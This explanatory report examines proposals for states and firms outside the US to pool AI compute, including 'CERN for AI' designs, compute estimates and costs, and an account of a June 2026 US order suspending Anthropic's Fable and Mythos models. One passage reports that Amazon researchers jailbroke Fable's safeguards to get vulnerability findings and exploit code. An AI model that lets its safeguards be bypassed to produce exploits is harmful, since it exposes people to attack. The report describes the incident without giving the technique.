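# Pooling Compute Among Follower States and Firms to Check a Leading AI Developer

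## What does pooling compute against a leader mean, and why is it being discussed?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips, in the electricity the chips draw, or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would give the same performance. Pooling compute means putting several owners' compute under a common plan. Politicians, companies and researchers outside the United States have proposed it so that no single developer, and no government with authority over that developer, goes unchecked. Specialists had discussed the idea for some time before heads of government raised it in speeches in June 2026, when an American order cut allied countries off from two of the world's most capable models.

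### Training, inference, leaders and followers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a developer's computers repeatedly feed the model text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, and slightly adjust the parameters. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and inference takes two per parameter for each token the model handles.

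Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so a single chip would need almost 500 years, and 10,000 chips working together would need about two and a half weeks. The leading developers' training runs are much larger.

The hard part of pooling compute is getting the chips to work together. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, which is why developers pack them into one site or join a few sites with very fast links. Running a trained model, known as inference, is far easier to split up, since a data centre in Madrid can answer one user while another in Toronto answers the next. Scattered chips can therefore be useful for running a model even when they are not yet useful for training one.

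At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models. "Frontier leader" can mean any of these companies or the United States, which hosts them. The distinction mattered in June, when Anthropic wanted to serve foreign customers and the US government stopped it. A follower is a state or firm with real AI resources whose models are behind the leader's. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are followers, and so is Meta, despite its wealth. Middle powers are states outside the United States and China with enough money, talent or industry to matter. They start with little compute, since the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

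### Latent and mobilised power, balancing and bandwagoning

Much of the disagreement about followers comes from counting two different things, latent power and mobilised power. Latent power consists of resources that could be turned into AI capability but haven't been yet. For example, the European Commission's technology package of 3 June 2026 targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software, but Nolan reports that the Commission has yet to confirm where the money will come from. Mobilised power is already organised and in use. For example, Anthropic agreed by May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity on chips already running in a cluster built by its competitor xAI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

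Committing large resources to AI does not guarantee frontier models. AI Frontiers puts Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, but rates Meta's models below those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the study of international relations, balancing means joining with others, or building up one's own strength, to limit the strongest actor. Canada's government did this in early June when it announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Bandwagoning means siding with the strongest actor to share in its gains. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals, although Washington was restricting their access to frontier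 models at the time.

Most governments do some of each. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Cohere executive A.J. Bhadelia said governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and build around the rest. So it is risky to read a speech about sovereignty as a commitment to a coalition.

### Three forms of pooling

Sharing machine time requires the least from members. Each owner keeps its own computers and lets the others use part of their capacity under agreed rules, much as European states already share supercomputers through EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys and runs them. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool compute capacity in a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Such a scheme spreads access and reduces idle time, but it does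 not by itself make possible a training run larger than the biggest single site can hold.

Buying jointly means that several governments or firms place one large order for chips, data centres or computing time. This gives them more bargaining power with suppliers and lets them buy things none of them could afford alone. AI Frontiers suggests as a model the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that several European governments procured together. A joint order settles who pays but not how the chips will be used, so members can still end up with separate machines doing separate work.

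The most extensive form of pooling is to fund a joint developer, a single organisation with its own staff and computers that trains models for all the members. Most "CERN for AI" plans, named after the European particle physics laboratory, are of this type. Only this form puts all the combined resources behind one model, but it requires members to agree on who runs the organisation, where it is based and who may use what it makes. A coalition would almost certainly need a joint developer to train a rival to the leader's best model, though shared or jointly bought machines might be enough if it only wants secure access to good models.

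### The June 2026 suspension

Mythos is a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From April 2026, the company gave access only to selected organisations, which used Mythos to repair their own systems in a programme called Project Glasswing. Before the order, those organisations were in more than 15 countries and included health, power and water bodies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of such partners. The same day, it released Fable 5 to the public, which is the same underlying model with strong safeguards.

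Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, then at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to comply. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed the order and the shutdown that night.

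The directive cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a report by Amazon researchers had triggered it. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit.

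Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom the company had shared the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what the report showed. A source familiar with the government's thinking responded that Anthropic had dismissed the problem and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Whoever was right, foreign governments had seen Washington remove a model from their hospitals, companies and agencies within a working day, without explaining its reasons to them.

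How much they lost in practice is less clear than the early headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports a complaint from Al Carns, a British member of parliament, that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. But Fable had been public for three days, so these were trials at most. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies cut off, but also reports that ENISA was still negotiating for access a few days before the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer to the EU in early June that lapsed within days, which fits better with ENISA losing promised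 access than losing a tool it was already using. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable to Fable.

Downing Street spent the days after the order lobbying for a British exemption, but failed to get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* attributes the widely repeated answer that there was "zero chance" to one unnamed source in the Telegraph, so the quote is weak evidence. The article adds that American officials thought any relaxation would more likely apply to all countries at once. Later events are stronger evidence that Britain got no exemption, because Fable returned for users worldwide on the same day and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American.

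### How allied governments reacted

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was the first G7 leader outside the United States whose response drew wide attention. On 14 June he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", and urged countries to build and diversify (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, the next day. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He also pleaded for continued access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, according to the fuller version of Chan's story in Newsday (2026).

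Diplomats told Reuters that G7 representatives had discussed, mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models. The allies' immediate response therefore leaned towards bandwagoning, with balancing as a hedge. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, gave the summit a more ambitious aim, saying the G7 should also produce "the second most capable AI" rather than leave second place to China.

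Calls for sovereignty were more prominent than calls for pooling. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to have its own language models. Many French politicians asked for more support for Mistral. Lagodinsky's consortium was one of the few proposals to name countries outside the EU that might contribute machines, although Macron also promoted a joint French and Indian effort.

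These ideas predate the order. Delegates had discussed a coalition of middle powers at a summit in New Delhi in February, and Canada had announced its plan, and Brussels its package, at the start of June. The order then demonstrated what dependence on the United States could mean in practice. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies the regulation of technology, told Nolan that people had long known about this dependence but had "never really felt" it.

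Wachter argued that if the capability gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not justify the cost, and that smaller, more efficient models and alliances would serve Europe better. AI Frontiers calls for more European capacity but would use much of it to host American models, arguing that a company that depends on European data centres and revenue would be more costly to restrict. Both positions allow followers to cooperate without building a joint rival to the leader. Wachter's position assumes that the gap stays small, while the AI Frontiers position assumes that the leader's government cares about lost business. The prospect of such losses did not hold Washington back on 12 June.

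The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Lutnick publicly confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Allied access to the newest models remained patchy. In September ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks but had no access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

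### Size, coherence and speed

Whether pooling could change this position depends on size, coherence and speed. On size, the followers' combined chips, money and staff need to come near what a leading developer uses. Coherence requires machines in different places to work on one task, and governments with different interests to keep to one plan, even when Washington offers some of them a separate deal. On speed, the coalition needs to get a capable model working before the leader has moved too far ahead for it to matter. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the bloc's data centre capacity in five to seven years, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about three months.

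## What joint projects have been proposed?

Most plans for a joint AI project go by the name "CERN for AI", because CERN's member governments share particle accelerators that no small country could have paid for alone. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, suggested an AI version in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Since then, research groups, think tanks and the president of the European Commission have used the name for very different plans, from better-funded research in Europe to a worldwide project that would take over the most dangerous AI development.

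### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, collected 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". According to the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they fall into four groups: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure European computing capacity, and a joint project to build frontier models. That summary is second-hand, and its writer drafted it with the AI model Claude, but published plans of all four kinds are easy to find.

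The longest campaign has been for a research institute, which the founders of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, began calling for in 2017. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* describes their plan as a central hub with a network of research clusters, which would work on every aspect of AI with public money and close links to industry. They wanted to make European research less fragmented and to get it more hardware. A rival group, ELLIS, preferred a network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and some of its members objected that AI researchers, unlike particle physicists, do not need their equipment in one place. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists another version, a "CERN for AI in Science" that the Commission's scientific advisers put forward in March 2024. Any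 of these could do good research, but an institute that publishes its results would do little to check the leading developer, which would benefit from them as much as anyone else.

Of the proposed projects, a shared computing facility is the closest to official policy. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe wanted to "replicate the success of CERN" as she announced €200 billion of AI investment, including the EU's AI gigafactories. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* pointed out that Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might be excluded because it is outside the EU.

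CAIRNE thought the Commission's comparison with CERN was unjustified. In Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, the confederation attributed CERN's success to features such as a founding treaty, stable public funding, and independence from industry, individual governments and the Commission. Each member country also sends one scientific and one political delegate to CERN's governing body. A privately built data centre that sells computing time to many customers has almost none of these features.

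A safety laboratory would study and test advanced models without trying to build better ones. The version Chatham House describes would need its own computing infrastructure and structured access to companies' models, which would let researchers examine a model under agreed conditions without taking a copy. Its need for access would make the laboratory dependent on the leader's cooperation. If Anthropic or the US government refused, it would have to work on older or weaker models.

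At least five fairly detailed proposals describe a joint developer that would train frontier models itself. They differ most in whether the United States and its companies would be members.

### Designs that include the leader

Followers can balance against the leader, in the strict sense, only through a project that excludes it. Projects that include the leader mainly aim either to give allies a share of the gains and some say over how it behaves, or to end the race by merging the competitors.

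Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied governments and the leading companies. Belfield would exclude China and thinks CERN is a poor model, both because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better precedent. The American company Lockheed Martin develops it with subcontractors, and allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands share the cost. The allies fall into three tiers, which reflect how much each pays, how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets access.

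In the AI version, allies would contribute money, researchers, chipmaking technology and electricity, and the companies could still profit from the results. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely, since Washington would have to either buy the companies for trillions of dollars or expropriate them and fight them in court. The partnership would start with a pilot project and expand if it went well. Later it would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield sets no fixed budget but expects costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars, similar to the F-35's initial cost. Belfield puts that cost at $400 billion and acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns.

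Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely corporate project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but the low one for feasibility looks right. Belfield's first argument for why Washington should want allies is that they would share the cost. Yet American companies were on course to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, a figure that *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites to show how far behind everyone else is. A government whose companies can raise that much needs Dutch or Canadian money less. The June 2026 order also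 suggests that Washington did not see its allies as partners whose consent it needed.

For the allies, joining would be closer to bandwagoning. They would pay for a place in a project led by the United States, and would mainly be balancing against China. They might still gain some influence. Belfield contrasts the partnership with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without Congress's knowledge, and expects allies to insist on consultation and several countries to debate the project in public. But this would restrain the United States only if it cared about keeping its partners.

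In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a civilian project with a wider membership. A small coalition of companies and countries would start it, and others would join until it became the world's leading AI developer. Brundage thinks the plan cannot ignore the United States or China, but he accepts that the lack of trust between them is a good reason for scepticism.

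Members would begin by designing chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable attackers. Then they would share safety research, test each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine computing power and trade secrets only after these steps, to train systems well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, partly by giving the world access to weaker versions of the most capable system. Brundage puts security first because thieves would otherwise probably steal whatever the members had invented together. He also argues that a single project with a large lead could take its time over a safety problem, which is difficult for companies with competitors close behind.

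Such a project could concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Brundage therefore proposes sharing decisions widely, even though the technology would be centralised. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves, the most consequential steps would need approval from a wide range of parties, and randomly selected people might make some choices. Brundage does not settle on a legal form, a budget or a division of commercial rights, and is unsure what to do about military uses. He also points out that a member with a secret AI programme could use its vote to slow the joint project while it caught up.

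The biggest obstacle to both designs is that the leading companies would have to give up much of their independence. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which favours an international inspection agency instead, argues that merging rival labs is much harder than founding a new institution, and that even Mistral would resist. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a version with a stronger incentive, in which frontier training would be centralised in one facility and only countries that made verifiable commitments to use compute safely could import enough chips to build up a large supply. That might persuade followers to join, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, which already decides who may buy the most advanced American chips.

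### Designs that exclude the leader

Belfield also considers what allies could do if the United States insisted on working alone. They could combine the chip supply chains of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield calls this a second-best option, useful mainly for persuading the Americans to include them, and doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. Three other groups of authors make a project without the United States their main plan.

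One of these plans grew out of EU politics. In July 2024 von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources, as CERN does. That September Juijn, Pataki and colleagues published *CERN for AI*, a design for a European institution that would build frontier models, which they wrote for the Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They want the EU to have "a seat at the table", a mild form of balancing, and the institution's scientific mission would be to make AI trustworthy.

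The proposed institution's staff would work together in a single talent hub, while its chips would be in one to five separate compute hubs. The proposal is to spend €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing infrastructure. Security would have several levels, so that researchers could work openly when that was responsible and under tighter protection otherwise. The institution's policy on publishing models would also depend on the circumstances. Companies could build on its basic research and, after rigorous screening, contribute funding. Participating governments and businesses would share the benefits.

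*Building CERN for AI*, a second report from the Center for Future Generations, published in 2025, recommends setting up the project as a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the same type of body as EuroHPC. Member countries would control it, with two expert boards alongside them. Membership would have several tiers and be open to countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, as well as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The research side would borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency known for giving programme managers wide freedom to start and stop projects.

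Using Article 187 would save time, because EU governments could create the body without negotiating a new treaty that every national parliament would have to ratify. But it would make the project less like CERN. CAIRNE's list included a founding treaty, independence from the Commission and purely public funding. The think tank's design has no treaty of its own and accepts private money. The Commission also has a seat on the governing board of every EU joint undertaking.

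The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues looks beyond Europe. Its 29 authors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It addresses middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers". The United States and China would be outside the partnership, but the *Blueprint* does not specify which countries should found it.

One paper compares four strategies by whether each would keep a country competitive, protect its sovereignty and be affordable. Importing closed models, which developers sell access to but don't publish, costs little at first, but the imports may be several months behind the frontier and the supplier can cut off access. Adopting open-weight models is also cheap and reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, though according to the paper these models are more than six months behind the best closed ones. Supporting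 a national champion gives a country partial sovereignty, but each country has to pay for its own infrastructure and still ends up behind. The paper concludes that only a multinational partnership does well on all three.

This comparison favours the memo's own proposal. Followers have experience with imports, open models and national champions, so the weaknesses of those strategies are well known. No one has yet built the partnership, so its high marks are a forecast. The gap for open models is also less certain than the comparison implies, because elsewhere the memo gives a gap of only three months for some capabilities. Its warning about imports was more accurate, as it raised the possibility of a full cut-off seven months before the US government ordered one.

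Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they contribute. Governments would oversee the partnership, but appointed managers would run it. The authors hope this would avoid the slow consensus-building that hampered some earlier international projects. They also think a public commitment to responsible development would attract researchers who are uneasy about the big companies.

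The founders would have to settle many of the details, including whether to license the models to members, run them centrally, publish them or use some combination. The proposal contains no total budget, only projections that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. However, a developer needs many experiments and often several large runs to stay competitive.

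Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June order, gives the most specific account of what an all-out attempt would involve. Leicht offers his plan both to readers who want to carry it out and to those who will take its demands as proof that it could never work. He says that in the real world "none of this will happen", and still thinks that middle powers' best option is to negotiate access and make American companies depend on them in return.

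Leicht's core members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but because of their ties to the United States, he doubts they would be reliable members. Other middle powers could pay for guaranteed access at a lower level, without full voting rights. He keeps the core small because each additional member is another government that Washington could persuade to leave.

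The project would have two separate parts. The first is a laboratory organised like a private company, which Leicht says is the only structure known to produce frontier models. A group of perhaps seven founders would lead it, chosen for their research judgement and their ability to build large organisations and deal with governments. Its staff would work in several cities. The laboratory would buy teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but largely ignore how those companies are organised now. Leicht argues that they have not come close to the frontier, and that top researchers would not join a continuation of them.

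The second part is a group of "project czars", one from each member government. Each would be a senior politician or official of roughly ministerial rank, with a team of policy specialists. They would explain the laboratory's work to their governments and warn the laboratory when it was about to do something a government would refuse to accept. They would have no role in technical operations, because Leicht fears that bureaucracy would slow the research. This is a sensible division of labour for everyday matters, but Leicht does not explain how the czars would resolve a serious disagreement. If one government wanted to release a model and another thought it too dangerous, neither the founders nor the czars would clearly have the authority to decide.

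Leicht expects the project to cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Governments would provide most of the money and own the company in return, an arrangement he compares to Airbus. They could sell part of the company later if it succeeded. Limits on withdrawing their stakes early would give members a reason to stay.

### Where the designs disagree

Proposals that exclude the United States differ on how close to the frontier a joint project must get. Leicht sees no point in a project that becomes a fast follower, a developer that stays a steady distance behind the leader. He argues that a second-best model will not protect anyone if Washington keeps the best models to itself, and that buying American models is cheaper than building a rival if Washington shares them. By that standard, even the "second most capable AI" that Cohere's Aidan Gomez proposed to the G7 would be a failure. Abecassis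 and colleagues expect even an unsuccessful attempt to bring researchers home, produce useful data and strengthen national AI industries, although they agree that only models competitive with the frontier would end members' dependence.

Leicht overlooks a less extreme case, in which access stops for a few weeks and then returns, as it did in June. A domestic model several months behind could keep hospitals and ministries running during such an interruption. It would help much less against a country whose AI gave it a decisive military advantage, which is Leicht's main concern.

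They also disagree about method. Leicht would copy the American approach of training on enormous numbers of the best chips, because no other approach has reached the frontier. Juijn and colleagues would divide the research between several approaches. Abecassis and colleagues hope that new algorithms will spare members from matching American spending, and point out that DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier for less. Leicht replies that published training costs for models like DeepSeek's leave out the experiments and much of the other computing a developer needs. Leicht also argues that if someone does find a better method, it will probably be a company that already has more chips and researchers. If Leicht is right, a budget of €30–35 billion is far too small to build a competitor to the leading models, though it could pay for a very good research institute.

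| Design | Members | Main purpose | Legal form and control | Budget | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | US, allied governments and leading companies | Share costs and benefits; keep a safe lead over China | Public-private partnership; tiers based partly on contributions | No fixed total; hundreds of billions of dollars | Inside, as leader |
| Brundage | A growing group of companies and countries | Develop advanced AI safely, without a race | Legal form undecided; many parties share decisions | None given | Inside |
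| Juijn and colleagues; Center for Future Generations | EU and European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European industry | EU joint undertaking; member countries in control, with two expert boards | €30–35 billion over three years for computing | Outside |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, not named individually | Frontier models without dependence on the US or China | Founders choose; managers run it under government oversight | No total given | Outside |
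| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia, with others invited | Match the frontier | Company mostly owned by governments; one czar per member | About $500 billion over four years | Outside |

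## How much compute could followers combine, and how much would they need?

Published budgets for a joint developer range from €30–35 billion to $500 billion, but the economic argument for sharing the cost is the same in each plan. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while inference costs grow with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on this difference. Several countries can split the cost of one training programme, and each still gets the whole model.

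If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training, matching that alone would cost Canada, with about 41 million people, roughly $240 per person. If Canada, Australia and the EU shared the cost among their 520 million people, it would be about $19 each. Sharing would not lower the cost of inference per person in this way, because each new member adds users who need more chips.

Pooling saves money only for a country that would otherwise have built its own model. A country that would otherwise have bought access from an American company pays extra to join, in return for some independence. The American companies also already spread their costs widely. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI serves around a billion users. That is almost twice the combined population of the EU, Canada and Australia. Pooling would therefore reduce the followers'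 disadvantage but not remove it.

### What followers have

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. On these figures, those six countries had about 7% as much compute as the United States and about a third as much as China.

The ratios are more useful than the totals, which are far too low for every country. The figures come from a list of known computing clusters kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, but believe the distribution is broadly representative. By December 2025 OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than the *Blueprint* counts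 in the whole United States.

Epoch AI has since produced better totals by a different method. It estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold, mainly from their revenue, then uses company disclosures and analysts' reports to work out who bought them. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Buyers need time to install chips, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

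Google owned about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Together with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, it owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The remaining 24% or so, nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, includes chips owned by Elon Musk's xAI and American cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so follower states and their companies must own well under 24%. Epoch AI does not break the remainder down by country.

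China's share depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. It was 15% in the list of known clusters in May 2025, but only about 5% in the estimates based on chip sales. The figures differ partly because the first covers clusters located in China, while the second covers chips that Chinese companies bought and leaves out smuggled ones. With a gap this large, China's share is not precise, and the same caution applies to the 7% for the rest of the G7.

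*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025. With 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, that would be at most 600,000 to 800,000. A European coalition could not simply pool all of these, because American companies often build data centres abroad and own some of the chips.

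Another way to estimate the followers' compute is to add up the machines they are known to run. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists clusters in operation on 1 July 2026. The largest in Europe's public sector is JUPITER in Germany, with 23,536 chips of the H100's generation. The list also has nearly 34,000 chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation:

- Mistral has 13,800 in France.
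- Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 in Munich.
- SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea have 4,000 each.
- SK Telecom in South Korea and E2E Networks in India have about 1,000 each.

A Blackwell chip performs roughly 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so together these machines equal about 108,000 H100s.

| Developer or site | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
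| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, December 2025 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, Indiana | about 700,000 | not given |
| The seven follower clusters above, July 2026 | about 108,000 | not given |

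The true total for followers is higher than 108,000. Air Street Press also lists other national machines, such as Alps in Switzerland and Isambard-AI in Britain, and private owners don't always disclose what they have. But even five times that figure would be less than New Carlisle alone has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. They find no major AI cluster operating in Australia, one of the three core members in Leicht's plan.

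Most of these machines are already in use. Scientists use JUPITER for climate models and other research, Mistral needs its chips for its own models and customers, and Deutsche Telekom sells computing time to industry. A coalition could use all 108,000 chips only if their current users gave them up.

Planned machines would make a bigger difference. South Korea has announced a national programme of 260,000 Blackwell chips, worth about 650,000 H100-equivalents, and the *Blueprint* expects the EU's five gigafactories to have at least 100,000 chips each. If the EU's chips are also Blackwells, the followers' total would rise to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and it matches the total capacity of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

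Follower companies in the United States have far more compute. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI were together using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI. An alliance between them could check a leading company but not the US government, which has authority over both. They have also shown little interest in checking a leader. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using a few months earlier.

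### What one training run needs

The machines that followers already have could, in principle, train a large model. The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 108,000 of them would need a little over four months to repeat the run, while New Carlisle could do it in about three weeks.

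This calculation assumes that machines in Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and India could work as efficiently as a single cluster, which they currently can't. It does support the *Blueprint*'s claim, surprising given the ratios above, that followers could soon have enough compute for a frontier model. They probably could, if the aim were to match one training run from 2025. The *Blueprint* adds that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

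They also project the cost of the leading run from Grok 4, which cost an estimated $480 million, including electricity and a share of the cost of the chips but not staff. They multiply this by 2.4 for each later year, the average growth rate between 2016 and 2024, which gives $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. For the leading cluster, they start from the $3 billion cost of xAI's hardware for Grok 3 and multiply by 1.9 a year, which gives $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028.

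Small changes in the assumed growth rate have large effects on the projected cost. The Center for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* says the cost of developing frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a $480 million run would cost $20.6 billion by 2028, three times the *Blueprint*'s figure. Other forecasts are just as far apart. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, while Belfield expected $1–10 billion by 2028.

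The *Blueprint*'s projection for clusters was too low. New Carlisle has already cost about $35 billion, over six times the *Blueprint*'s figure for 2026 and well above its figure of $20.6 billion for 2028. The comparison isn't exact, because the $35 billion includes buildings and power equipment and the *Blueprint* counts only computing hardware. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing hardware makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost, so the hardware at New Carlisle alone has probably passed the 2028 figure.

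The other projection is harder to check because developers don't publish what their latest training runs cost, but OpenAI's budget allows a rough test. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly equally between serving users and research and development (R&D). If the split was the same in 2026, about $25 billion went to R&D. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took about 10% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. The same share in 2026 would be $2.5 billion spread over several models, which is compatible with the projected $1.15 billion for the largest.

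The $25 billion figure matters more for a coalition because it is the fixed cost of staying at the frontier for a year. It is over 20 times the projected cost of the leading training run. Juijn and colleagues' three-year computing budget would cover about half of what OpenAI would spend on R&D compute over three years at its 2026 rate.

### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht gives the only itemised budget for matching the frontier. Leicht, who is not a specialist in chips or data centres, warns that individual figures could be far off but expects them to be the right order of magnitude.

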